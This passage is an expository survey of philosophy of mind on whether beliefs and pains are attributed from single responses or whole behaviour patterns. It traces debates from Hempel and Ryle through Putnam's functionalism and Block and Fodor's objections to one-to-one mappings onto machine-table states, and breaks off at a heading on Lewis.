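# Attributing mental states from whole patterns of behaviour, and matching them to computational states

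## The two questions and the terms they use

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe, want, feel and intend. Philosophers call this practice common-sense psychology, or folk psychology, and since the 1930s they have argued over two questions about it. The first is whether a single response can show that something believes or feels, or whether only a broad and flexible pattern of behaviour can. The second is whether each everyday category, such as belief or pain, corresponds to exactly one kind of state in a precise description of how a mind processes information.

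A woman who believes that a shop is shut may walk past it without trying the door, drive to another one, or leave her purse at home. She may call "it's shut" over the fence to a neighbour setting out with a shopping bag. She may infer that there will be no milk for breakfast and that nobody is there to take in her parcel. She may feel annoyed that the shop is shut, or relieved if she owes the shopkeeper money. If she sees a customer come out with a loaf, she will probably be surprised.

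None of this has to happen. If she needs nothing from the shop, the belief may make no difference to her day. If she wants to read the opening hours on the door, she will walk up to the shop because she thinks it is shut. She may spitefully tell the neighbour that it is open. Most of the same behaviour can also have other causes, since a woman who thinks the shop is open but cannot stand the owner also walks past. The first question, then, is what would show that she believes the shop is shut. Even when everyone agrees that she does, a second question remains about what the belief is in her head.

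Atomistic attribution rests on one response or one internal feature, taken by itself, as in "she told the neighbour it was shut, so she believes it". Attributing the belief from a single feature of a brain scan would also be atomistic. Holistic attribution rests on a whole pattern of behaviour and on the other states attributed along with the belief: she said it was shut, she likes the neighbour, she wants bread, and she is driving to the next village.

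### Attitudes, roles and computational states

A mental state is a condition of a mind, such as believing, wanting, fearing or being in pain. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. People can believe something without thinking about it, so the woman still believes that the shop is shut while she is asleep. Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a proposition. The woman believes that the shop is shut, her son hopes that it is, and the neighbour doubts it, so the three have different attitudes to the same proposition.

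Pain doesn't fit this form well, because a toothache is not obviously an attitude toward something that can be true or false. In *Mental Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson used the verbs of propositional attitude as his test of what counts as mental, and he granted that pains seem a doubtful case. Conclusions about belief may therefore not apply to pain.

Accounts differ on what the woman's belief consists in. Representationalists say it is an internal representation with the content "the shop is shut" that plays the right causal role. Dispositionalists say it is her readiness to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, in the ways typical of that belief. Interpretationists say she has the belief if attributing it to her, along with others, explains her behaviour well.

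Functionalism is compatible with all of these. It is the view that a state's causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states make it the mental state it is, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an openly simplistic definition of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role in humans, and something made of silicon might play it in a Martian. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation.

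Functionalists usually define a belief by four sorts of causal relation, two involving its causes and two its effects. Looking at the lowered shutters typically causes her belief that the shop is shut, and so does inferring it from "today is a holiday" and "the shop shuts on holidays". The belief combines with a desire for bread to produce an intention to go elsewhere, and in conditions that favour sincerity it leads her to say that the shop is shut. One can think of a dispositionalist as a functionalist who defines a belief only by its effects.

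These definitions are loose. They use terms such as "tends to" and "moaning", which are not terms of any program. A computational state is identified by its place in a formal description of how a system processes information, such as a program or a machine table, which lists what a machine does next for each state and input. The second question is whether each of the loose everyday categories corresponds to a state defined this exactly. Multiple realisation is no objection to such a match, since two computers with very different hardware can run the same program.

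The question is also about types rather than tokens. A type is a kind of state, and a token is one instance of it. If a woman has a headache on Monday and another on Thursday, she has had two tokens of one type. Davidson pointed out that the philosopher Charles Taylor had confused the two. Taylor had written that nobody has grounds for identifying mind with brain unless a given brain process invariably accompanies "a given mental event". But a particular event happens only once, so nothing can invariably accompany it, and Taylor must have meant kinds of event. Davidson held that every individual pain is a physical event, but that pain as a type doesn't match any physical type. These claims are consistent because the first is about tokens and the second is about types.

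### How a mapping can fail

In a one-to-one mapping, each type of mental state corresponds to exactly one type of computational state, and vice versa. Davidson allowed that if a mental term applies to only finitely many events, somebody could in principle write a physical description that fits all and only those events by joining a long, uninstructive series of descriptions with "or". Somebody could do the same with computational states (pain is state 4 of this system, or state 19 of that one, or ...) and call the result a match. Because this method would produce a pairing for any word, the question of whether a one-to-one mapping exists is only interesting for narrowly specified states.

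How narrowly we categorise mental states also matters. "The belief that the shop is shut" is a much narrower category than "belief", and a mapping might work for one but not the other.

A mapping fails by being one-to-many when one everyday category covers several computational kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes a proposal by the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen that divides beliefs into two kinds. Mundane beliefs, such as that the light switch is to the left, guide practical action and tend to do so well when they are true. Groupish beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, serve to signal group membership, whether or not they are true. If he is right, and if the difference in causes and effects goes with a difference in processing, then the everyday category "belief" covers two computational kinds.

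It can also fail by being many-to-one. Most people believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on without end. It is implausible that anyone has a separate record for each belief. One stored number, or one mental map of the solar system, could underlie them all. Similarly, the woman's beliefs that the shop is shut on Sundays, on Monday mornings and after six may all draw on one remembered picture of the card in the window.

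A many-to-many failure is more complicated. Suppose she once learned a list of word pairs, such as "bird" with "truck", and two weeks later cannot recall them. By everyday standards she has forgotten them. Yet people often relearn such pairs faster than they first learned them, so she may still have some record of them. If asked whether there are fewer than eleven planets, she knows the answer at once, though quite possibly she had never stored that fact and worked it out on the spot. Some of what she knows is stored and some is not, and the same is true of what she has forgotten, so the everyday distinction between knowing and having forgotten does not match the distinction between stored and not stored.

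These failures are not equally bad for common-sense psychology. Splitting a word in two would repair the first, and treating a family of beliefs as one would repair the second. The third would need both repairs, and it is fair to wonder how much of the everyday scheme would be left after them.

### Three claims that go by the name of holism

Much of the literature on both questions uses the word "holism", and it uses it for at least three different claims.

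One is a claim about evidence, and it underlies holistic attribution. What someone says or chooses is evidence of a particular belief only against a background of other beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears. As Davidson put it, "There is no assigning beliefs to a person one by one". W. V. Quine had made a similar point about science, where an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with many background assumptions, any of which might be at fault.

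Another is about which states can exist alone. The philosopher Jerry Fodor insisted that a creature could have one belief and no others, and Block (1998), in *Holism*, reports that he called such minds "punctate". A holist of this second sort says that nothing has any beliefs until it has many. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, gave an example close to Fodor's limit, a thermostat that switches the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, switches it on at a degree below, and in between leaves things as they are. McCarthy credited it with just three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no belief about whether the heat is on. He admitted that he was partly trying to provoke, but he maintained that the attribution was legitimate.

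The third claim is content holism, the view that what a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. The woman's four-year-old son also believes that the shop is shut, but he has no idea what wages, rent or opening hours are. A content holist says that he and his mother do not believe quite the same thing. Content atomism is the opposite view, that a belief's content does not depend on its relations to any other belief. Molecularism falls between the two. It holds that content depends on a small part of the web of beliefs, which people with very different opinions can share. In Block's example, a molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch". Similarly, "shut" might mean "not serving customers", and since the boy knows that much, he and his mother would share a belief.

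It is easy to slide from the first of these claims to the third. Davidson held both, but he marked the step between them with a comparison to length. If one rod is longer than a second and the second longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

If someone found three rods such that the first was longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, no assignment of numbers could record their lengths consistently. So measuring any one rod already assumes a theory that covers all of them. He said the same is true of beliefs, and added that the content of an attitude "derives from its place in the pattern". The comparison with length supports only the point about evidence, not this further claim about content. A doctor may need to know a patient's temperature, travel history and blood count before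 she diagnoses malaria, but the disease itself is an infection with a parasite.

The second claim is also separate from the third. Someone might think that nothing counts as a believer until it has thousands of beliefs, and still think that each belief gets its content from a direct link to something in the world.

### Why an answer to one question leaves the other open

The two questions allow four combinations of answers, and each has had a defender, or something near one.

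| | One-to-one mapping | No such mapping |
|---|---|---|
| **Atomistic attribution** | McCarthy, on thermostats | Carl Hempel |
| **Holistic attribution** | Hilary Putnam, in the 1960s | Davidson |

Putnam identified mental states with the states in a machine table. On that view, believing that it will rain is one state of the machine, but it leads to carrying an umbrella only if the machine is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. Carrying an umbrella is therefore weak evidence of the belief on its own. Davidson agreed that attributing mental states requires the whole pattern of behaviour, but denied that strict laws connect mental kinds with physical ones. He did not write about computational kinds, so his place in this report's table rests on the assumption that his denial applies to them too.

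McCarthy's place needs a larger qualification. With the thermostat, each belief corresponds to one state of the device, so you can tell which belief it has by looking at that state. But somebody first has to choose the scheme that pairs beliefs with states, and McCarthy judged such schemes as wholes. He asked whether the beliefs were reasonably consistent, whether they changed sensibly with new input, whether the machine's behaviour made sense as a way to reach its goals, and whether a more economical scheme would do as well. For anything much more complicated than a thermostat, that puts him nearer the bottom row. Fodor would fit the top row no better, even though he thought a mind could have a single belief, because his atomism concerns what can exist and what fixes content, not what counts as evidence.

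Hempel and other logical behaviourists of the 1930s held that a statement about a mental state means the same as some statement about observable conditions. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism, "Henry has a toothache" means only that Henry will tend, if nothing interferes, to hold his jaw and to groan or yell. The translation includes no other mental state, so each mental term has its own evidence. Hempel and Davidson are in the same column for different reasons. Davidson thought that mental kinds do not correspond to physical kinds, whereas Hempel treated "toothache" as shorthand for the tests, not as the name of a further inner state that could correspond to anything.

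## From one behavioural test per mental term to patterns of behaviour, 1935–1963

In the 1930s the logical positivists, a movement of philosophers centred on Vienna, wanted any competent observer to be able to check every claim in every science. They thought that only the language of physics made this possible, so they wanted to connect each sentence of psychology with sentences in that language. In "The Logical Analysis of Psychology" (1935), Carl Hempel translated "Paul has a toothache" into a list of test sentences, which give the conditions that would verify it. Critics have quoted this example ever since. Crawford points out in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that the list covers Paul's words and gestures, but also his blood pressure, his digestion and processes in his central nervous system.

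Hempel gave each mental term its own list of tests that mentioned no other mental states, because a sentence such as "Paul wants to see a dentist" would itself have needed a list of tests before anyone could check it. The list is long and does not rely on a single response, but an investigator could in principle work through it without knowing anything else about Paul's mind.

Crawford argues that most later philosophers misread Hempel when they took him to be saying that "Paul has a toothache" means the same as the list. Nobody could discover that toothaches affect digestion just by thinking about the word "toothache", and Hempel surely knew that. He and his fellow positivist Rudolf Carnap used "translation" in a weaker sense, which required only a true statement of the form "Paul has a toothache if and only if these physical conditions hold". In this sense, "has a heart" and "has kidneys"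 might translate each other if they apply to the same animals, although they differ in meaning. Carnap allowed the inference from one sentence to the other to rest on laws of nature as well as laws of logic, so finding a translation was a job for experimenters.

On this reading the programme depended on future scientific discoveries, and Carnap admitted in 1938 that the one needed for "angry" had not yet been made. Nobody knew what happened in the nervous systems of all angry people and no one else. Outward signs could not be used instead, because a person with strong self-control might suppress them.

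### Belief as a tendency

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the official doctrine, which he traced mainly to Descartes. According to this doctrine, words like "believe" and "hope" stand for episodes in a stream of consciousness that only the person having them can inspect, or for tendencies to have such episodes. If that were right, he argued, a teacher or a friend could never be sure that any remark about someone else's mind was true. Yet people make such remarks all the time, mostly get them right, and know how to correct the ones they get wrong.

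He thought that the doctrine put minds in the wrong category. A visitor to Oxford makes the same kind of mistake if they see the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then ask where the University is. The University is just the way everything they have seen is organised. Someone who knows everything that a believer does, feels and is ready to do, and then asks to see the belief, is likewise looking for an extra item.

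*The Concept of Mind* therefore classes "believe" as a tendency verb, giving the example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He readily tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. Ryle said that these things hang together "on a common propositional hook", because the phrase "thin ice" would come into a description of any of them.

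No single item on this list is a test of the belief, and the list is open-ended. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, quotes Ryle as saying that a belief shows itself "in a thousand different situations". Ryle also did not try to keep mental words out of his descriptions. Warning someone, for example, involves intending them to take care as well as making a noise. Ryle counted silent thoughts and feelings as manifestations of belief too, which is why Curry thinks it is a mistake to call him a logical behaviourist.

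In the skating passage, Ryle says that a person who knows that the ice is thin, "and also cares", will tend to behave in these ways as well. This qualification points to a difficulty, because believing needs it just as much as knowing does. A skater who believes that the ice is thin, but has bet that he can fall through it and climb out, will head for the middle.

### No act belongs to one belief

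In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each turned this into a general objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Gene, who believes it is going to rain but leaves his raincoat and umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

1. A belief leads to an act only together with desires and further beliefs. Gene's belief would make him take the umbrella if he wanted to stay dry, and if he also believed that the umbrella did not leak.
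2. So one belief can go with many different acts, and one act with many different beliefs, as with the woman who walks past the shop.
3. So "Gene believes that it will rain" is not equivalent to "Gene will take an umbrella if he goes out". The behaviourist has to add conditions: he will take it if he wants to stay dry, believes that it works, and so on.
4. Those conditions contain "wants" and "believes". If the behaviourist now translates "Gene wants to stay dry", the result is something like "Gene will take an umbrella if he believes that it will rain". The belief that the translation was supposed to remove has come back.

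Making the list of acts longer does not help. Gene doesn't wear a raincoat, run for shelter or stay indoors either, because all of these acts depend on the same missing desire.

Experimental psychologists had a version of the same problem. Behaviourists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner tried to explain what animals do from stimuli and responses alone. But experimenters typically keep their rats well below normal body weight so that food will work as a reward. Critics pointed out that this amounts to assuming that the rats are hungry and want the food. Experimenters also assume that human subjects want to cooperate and have understood the instructions.

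How serious the objection is depends on what the behaviourist was trying to do. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, counts it as a problem for Ryle, and it is one if Ryle wanted to say what belief is in terms of behaviour alone. But Ryle never promised to get rid of mental words, so for him the circle might show only that nobody can explain talk of belief without talk of desire. The objection is worse for Hempel, who did promise a list in physical terms. He could rely on the entries about the nervous system, since those do not depend on what Paul wants. But he would then need to find a brain process that occurs in all and only people with toothaches, or in all and only people who expect rain. No list of behavioural tests can show whether mental categories match internal states that neatly. Functionalists later avoided the circle by defining the whole set of mental states together.

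### Two people with umbrellas

A small calculation shows how little one act settles. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs 1 unit, and that the umbrella keeps its owner completely dry. Carrying it is then worthwhile when

p × c > 1

where p is the probability that the person gives to rain and c is the cost of getting wet. Ruth thinks rain unlikely but hates getting wet, so that p is 0.2, c is 10 and the product is 2. Tom is fairly sure that it will rain but doesn't much mind. For him p is 0.8, c is 2 and the product is 1.6. Both of them carry an umbrella.

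Anyone who gives rain a probability above zero will find an umbrella worth carrying if they dislike getting wet enough. Someone without an umbrella may be certain of rain and, like Gene, not mind it. We can distinguish Ruth from Tom by looking at further choices they make.

| Choice | Ruth (p = 0.2, c = 10) | Tom (p = 0.8, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella at a cost of 1 | Yes, since 2 > 1 | Yes, since 1.6 > 1 |
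| Carry a heavier one at a cost of 1.8 | Yes, since 2 > 1.8 | No, since 1.6 < 1.8 |
| Pay 5 for a ticket worth 10 if it rains | No, since 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Yes, since 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Pay a toll of 5 to cross a stream by a bridge and not get soaked wading | Yes, since 10 > 5 | No, since 2 < 5 |

The heavier umbrella separates Ruth from Tom, but it doesn't show whether they differ in their beliefs or their desires. A third person who gives rain a 50% chance and minds wetness at 4 has the same product as Ruth, 2, and would make the same choice as her about an umbrella, however heavy it was. The ticket is more useful because its value depends on the probability of rain and not on how much anyone minds getting wet. The choice between the bridge and wading depends on how much someone minds getting wet, not on the probability of rain, because anyone who wades is certain to be soaked.

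We can even work out the belief without any betting. The most that Ruth would put up with to have an umbrella is p × c, which is 2. The most she would put up with to avoid a soaking that was otherwise certain is c, which is 10. Dividing 2 by 10 gives 0.2, her probability of rain. For Tom, the same calculation is 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8.

This reasoning still assumes that Ruth trusts the ticket seller, thinks the bridge is safe, and minds stream water as much as rain. Perhaps she really thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and refused the ticket because she disapproves of gambling. But she paid the toll of 5, so staying dry is worth at least 5 to her, and an umbrella would then be worth at least 0.8 × 5 = 4. If she leaves behind an umbrella that costs 3 to carry, the gambling explanation fails. A determined sceptic could save it by adding another desire, such as a strong desire to avoid large umbrellas.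 He could keep doing this whatever the evidence, but he would need a new assumption for each new choice, while "20% and 10" explains them all.

### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, argued that these difficulties apply even to pain, although people wince without first consulting their beliefs. He had read the paper as a talk in December 1961, and Crawford dates it to 1963. According to Putnam, no philosopher still expected a complete translation, but many thought some statement about behaviour follows from the meaning of "pain", if only a loose one such as "people in pain normally wince". He wanted to refute this weaker view too.

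Putnam compared pain with polio. After the discovery of the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms, but without the virus, had not had polio at all. If "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, the doctors would have been contradicting themselves or changing the word's meaning. Putnam thought the word had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms. He thought that pain, likewise, is what normally causes wincing and groaning, and that a cause is not made up of its effects.

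Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" to show that the effects could be missing altogether. The adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, scream, sweat or grit their teeth. They may say they are in agony, but in pleasant, well-modulated voices. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they suppress the signs for ideological reasons they consider important.

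A behaviourist could point out that their children still cry. Putnam replied by supposing that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and sharing the adults' views about showing pain. He thought it would be absurd to conclude that these people could not feel pain.

A better reply for the behaviourist is that something can have a disposition it never displays, as a glass can be fragile and never break. Putnam says that super-spartans need a great effort of will to keep still, so they are disposed to wince and would if they stopped trying not to. He also considered a super-spartan who converts to our ways and begins to groan. He objected that if the behaviourist relies on this convert, then it would have been improper to say that the species felt pain if the convert had never lived. That is a fair objection to a behaviourist who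 insists on an actual groan, but not to one who says that super-spartans *would* groan if they converted, because that was true before any of them did.

The reply is weak because it relies on the words "if they stopped trying". Trying is a mental state, and so is the conviction that it is shameful to wince. The behaviourist can therefore keep the tie between pain and behaviour only by mentioning other mental states, as Chisholm and Geach had already concluded about belief. Putnam similarly concluded that pain produces behaviour only in the context of beliefs, desires and ideological attitudes.

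He also imagined "super-super-spartans", who never even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. A behaviourist might dismiss the story as untestable, since these people act exactly like people who have never felt pain. Putnam answered that investigators could examine their brains. Finding an electrical spike that accompanies pain in ordinary humans would not prove much, because a spike could have almost any cause and these brains might be unusual. But if human brains gave off waves that a fairly simple code turned into coherent English that matched people's thoughts, and the same code worked on the super-super-spartans, hardly anything except their thoughts could explain the result.

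The spike is like the single umbrella, and the decoded waves are like the long run of choices, because a rich and coherent pattern is compatible with far fewer explanations than one signal is. But the pattern is still only evidence. Putnam added that investigators might later detect another kind of wave, which decoded into gloating about how the first kind had fooled them. They would then have good reason to doubt that these people were in pain, however convincing the earlier pattern had been.

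Ryle could accept most of this about evidence, but philosophers still disagreed about whether a belief is anything more than the pattern. According to Curry, Ryle's account was close to orthodox for about a decade, until Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) turned most philosophers against it. In Curry's example, a niece freely confesses a misdeed to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. Ryle could agree that she would not have confessed without the belief, but Davidson also required a mental event that produced the confession, such as a feeling of comfort. Later philosophers treated the belief itself as a working part of the mechanism that produces the action. Curry argues that there is no good evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs in this way, though he leaves open what cognitive science will find inside them. Ruth's choices don't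 settle the question either, because they would be the same whether something in her brain stores the value 0.2 and helps to produce them or 0.2 is only a convenient summary of how she chooses.

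## Mental states as functional states, 1960–1980

In the 1960s several philosophers wanted an account that kept mental states tied to behaviour but also let those states depend on one another. They found a model in computing. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* gives the complete machine table of a device that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). The device has two states, S1 and S2, and is in S1 when a new customer arrives.

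| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A nickel goes in** | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| **A dime goes in** | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

A customer with two nickels gets nothing for the first and a Coke for the second. Because the same coin can have different effects, a list that pairs each coin with one result can't describe the machine. To be in S2 is just to be in the second of two states that are connected to each other, to coins and to drinks in the way the four boxes specify. It could be a dropped lever, a charge in a circuit, or a clerk behind the panel who remembers that he is holding a nickel.

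Each box is a conditional about what would happen. A device fits the table only if all four conditionals are true of it, including those for coins that nobody ever puts in. Block (1996) points out in *What is Functionalism?* that without this requirement, even a bucket of water could pass for a counting machine.

One could call S1 "wanting a dime" and S2 "wanting a nickel". Nobody thinks a drinks machine wants anything, but a functionalist might make the same kind of claim about a vastly larger table describing a person.

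### Putnam's hypothesis about pain

*What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007, first published in 1980) traces how Putnam came to this idea. In 1960 Putnam compared people's mental states with the states in a machine table but refused to identify the two, and over the next few years he moved closer to doing so. His *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) then proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, like the claim that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. People can tell that they are in pain without knowing about machine tables, just as they can tell that a stove is hot without knowing about molecules.

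He used two technical terms. A probabilistic automaton is a machine whose table gives a probability for each output and next state instead of fixing them. A Description of a system, with a capital D, is a true statement that the system has states connected to one another, and to its inputs and outputs, with the probabilities in some particular table. The hypothesis then has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
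2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For every Description of that kind there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it is receiving one or more of them.

Putnam admitted that clause 1 is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The substance is in clauses 2 and 4, but he only sketched the kind of Description they require. The organism needs something like an order of preference, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally respond to damage or to dangerous temperatures and pressures. The inputs in clause 4 come from these sensors, and the organism must rank them as very bad. Clause 3 prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single organism that can feel pain.

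Putnam called the table state that a system occupies at a given moment its Total State, which includes everything about the system that affects what it will do next. This account does not equate pain with any single Total State, such as the one in column S1 or S2 of a table. A hungry dog that treads on a thorn is in a different Total State from a well-fed dog that does the same, but both are in pain. In the drinks machine example, being in pain is more like receiving a nickel than like being in S2, since a nickel can arrive in either state. But the input counts as painful only because of its place in the whole organisation, so the pain belongs to the organism and not to its sensors.

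Short summaries of Putnam tend to leave out this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him as identifying mental states with machine table states. According to Block, Putnam's 1967 paper only came close to this view, but he defended a version of it in his lectures of the late 1960s that allowed one mental state to correspond to several table states joined by "or".

Putnam argued that if pain were a brain state, the same physical and chemical state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they were in pain, and could never occur in anything incapable of pain. He granted that evolution might have produced such a state, since it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals separately. But the brain-state theory requires a shared state for every mental state, so it would fail if hunger alone had a different chemistry in mammals and octopuses.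 Against the behaviourists, he imagined two animals with cut motor nerves, only one of which still has working pain fibres. Neither can do anything, but the one with working pain fibres can feel pain and the other can't.

Putnam still took similar behaviour in two animals as some reason to suspect that they have a similar functional organisation, and as a much weaker reason to suspect that they are physically alike.

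### The one-to-one thesis

Putnam expected the hard part to be getting from models of particular species to one general form that covers them all. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, examined a stricter thesis that would have supplied such a form. According to this thesis, every creature with a mind has a unique best Description, and under that Description each type of psychological state corresponds to exactly one machine table state:

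a creature is in psychological state M at time t ↔ it is in machine table state S at time t

The word "best" is needed because everything fits some table. A stone, for example, fits the table of a machine with only one state. Block and Fodor accepted that the thesis improves on behaviourism, because it distinguishes states by their links to one another as well as by their effects on behaviour. They then raised six objections of widely varying strength.

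Philosophers distinguish occurrent mental states, such as sensations and passing thoughts, from dispositional ones, such as beliefs and desires, which people have even when nothing is going through their minds. A defender of the thesis could say that a creature's occurrent state is the table state it is in now, and that its dispositional states are the other states in its table. But a machine can enter any state in its table, so every dispositional state would have to be one that can also be occurrent. This works for some dispositions, since a person who speaks French is sometimes speaking French, but Block and Fodor argued that it fails for belief, because nobody "is believing" that the shop is shut.

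English grammar is weak evidence about minds, and Block and Fodor allowed that psychologists might one day find a reason to recognise unconscious episodes of believing. A better argument for the same conclusion is that the woman still believes the shop is shut while she drives, quarrels and sleeps, although each of these would move a machine to a new state. The objection only rules out matching her belief with a single table state. The belief could still correspond to a property of her whole table. In Block and Fodor's deliberately far-fetched example, a creature believes that the sun is 93 million miles away if and only if the first n columns of its table contain only odd numbers. On this view, two creatures with the same table would still have the same psychology.

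### Many states at once

A probabilistic automaton is in only one table state at a time. It can pass through a series of states, so the thesis allows for a worry that leads to a plan and then to an act. But a person can have a headache, hear a doorbell and think about lunch all at once, and what she does may depend on all three. So either a person is not a single automaton, or her psychological states are not table states.

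Block and Fodor themselves proposed repairing the one-to-one thesis by describing the creature as a set of automata that run in parallel and send signals to one another. Each psychological state could then be a table state of one of these automata.

Suppose the drinks machine also has a cooler, which is either on or off. We can describe the whole device with two tables of two states each, or with one table of four states (S1 with the cooler on, S1 with it off, and so on). In the combined table, S2 is spread over two of the four columns. With 20 such two-state parts, the combined table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and any one part is "on" in 524,288 of them. An algorithm can turn any set of parallel automata into an equivalent single automaton, but Block and Fodor pointed out that the two descriptions cannot both be the best one. A state with its own column in the parallel description may be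 spread over half a million columns in the single one, so whether there is a one-to-one mapping depends on which description we choose.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman later took the repair further. In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), he and Ron Chrisley contrasted functionalism about single, indivisible states with what they called virtual machine functionalism. A virtual machine is one that software creates, such as a word processor or a chess program. A word processor may hold a document, check its spelling and count down to the next automatic save, all at once. These processes run at different speeds, affect one another and can start or stop separately. Some may run for a long time without changing anything on the screen. If minds are like this, a person's "current state" is just a list of what her parts are doing. Being worried about money might be the state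 of one part, or a relation between several.

This makes a mapping more plausible than it was with one big table. It is also harder to check from outside, because many parts affect behaviour only through other parts, and a single act gives little information about any of them.

### What pain feels like

Two states can have the same connections to everything else and yet, it seems, feel different. In a later illustration, Block imagines identical twins, one of whom has had colour-inverting lenses in his eyes since birth. At 21, both call grass "green" and stop at red lights, but grass may look to one twin the way fire hydrants look to the other.

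Block and Fodor thought a functionalist could reply in two ways. One reply is that the laws of nature may rule such cases out, so that anything that changed how a state feels would also change what it does. The other is that a difference in feeling doesn't matter to psychology if it has no effect on anything. If everyone turned out to feel something slightly different in the state we call pain, we would probably say that pain feels different to different people, not that only one of them is ever in pain. But if a state could have all of pain's connections and no feeling at all, the second reply would force a functionalist to say that someone who feels nothing is in pain, which Block and Fodor found totally unacceptable.

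If the objection succeeds, it refutes far more than the thesis about machine tables, because no pattern of causes and effects would be enough for pain. They did not claim that it succeeds, and they set it aside for the rest of the paper. The objection mostly does not apply to belief. Block asks us to imagine two people who match in all their causes and effects, although one believes p and disbelieves q while the other believes q and disbelieves p. It is hard to see how there could be such a pair.

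Block later suggested that a pain might be a compound of a feeling and a functional role. After a frontal lobotomy, patients typically report that they still have their pains but that the pains no longer bother them. If the feeling can occur without its usual functional role, the everyday word "pain" covers two different things, and matching it to one computational state would leave one of them out.

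### Small differences that spread

Two machine table states are the same only if they have the same outputs and lead to the same next states. This standard is far too strict for people. If Ann's most likely response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and Bob's is "darn", then by this standard they do not have the same type of pain.

A difference in one state can also make other states different. Suppose two drinks machines differ in one box. If someone puts in a dime when the first machine is in S2, it returns a nickel with the Coke, while the second keeps the change. Their S2 states are therefore different. Their S1 states are then different too, because a nickel moves each machine from S1 into a state that the other machine does not have. If every state eventually leads to every other, a single difference leaves two machines with no states in common. Ann and Bob would share no pains, no desires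 to avoid pain, and no beliefs that interact with those desires.

This is the hardest of the six objections to answer. It shows that the standard for when two table states are the same cannot also be the standard for mental states. A coarser standard that counts only some of a state's connections might still work. Block thinks a functionalist may be able to find something common to all pains in this way, but that beliefs will be harder, because there is no agreed method for deciding which of a belief's connections matter.

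### More beliefs than a list can hold

A machine table has a finite number of columns, but a person could believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on without end. Nobody can hold all of these beliefs, but Block and Fodor attribute this to limits of memory and lifespan, not to the way people represent arithmetic. If they are right, there are more possible beliefs than columns in any table, so beliefs and columns cannot be matched one to one. A critic could count only the beliefs that a person could hold within those limits, which would make the list finite but impractically long.

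The objection doesn't apply to what Block and Fodor called computational states. They used the term for any machine state that one can specify by the machine's inputs, outputs or table states, such as having just passed through 372 table states or having just proved Fermat's last theorem. There are infinitely many computational states, and Block and Fodor noted that a correspondence with psychological states must exist as long as psychological states are countable (that is, one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on).

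That is a very weak requirement. Even the drinks machine has infinitely many computational states in this sense, such as having sold one Coke, two Cokes or three. It keeps no record of its sales, so these states don't affect what it does next, whereas a belief can affect what a person does next. A mapping onto computational states is only interesting if the states affect what the program does.

Block and Fodor's last objection is that a list of states, such as S1 and S2, cannot represent how beliefs are related. The belief that it is cold is somehow part of the belief that it is cold and wet, but S1 and S2 are not parts of anything. This does not strictly refute a one-to-one mapping, since we could pair beliefs with columns and ignore how the beliefs are related, but the pairing would be useless to psychology. Like beliefs, sentences are unlimited in number and share parts. Linguists explain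 both features by supposing that speakers build sentences from a fixed vocabulary by fixed rules. Block and Fodor thought that psychological states, or many of them, must form a set generated in the same way.

They concluded that philosophers had been wrong to decide in advance what makes two mental states the same. Physicists classify particles by charge rather than by distance from the North Pole because only charge appears in fundamental laws. Likewise, the laws of psychology, once discovered, will determine which mental states count as the same.

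### Lewis's definitions

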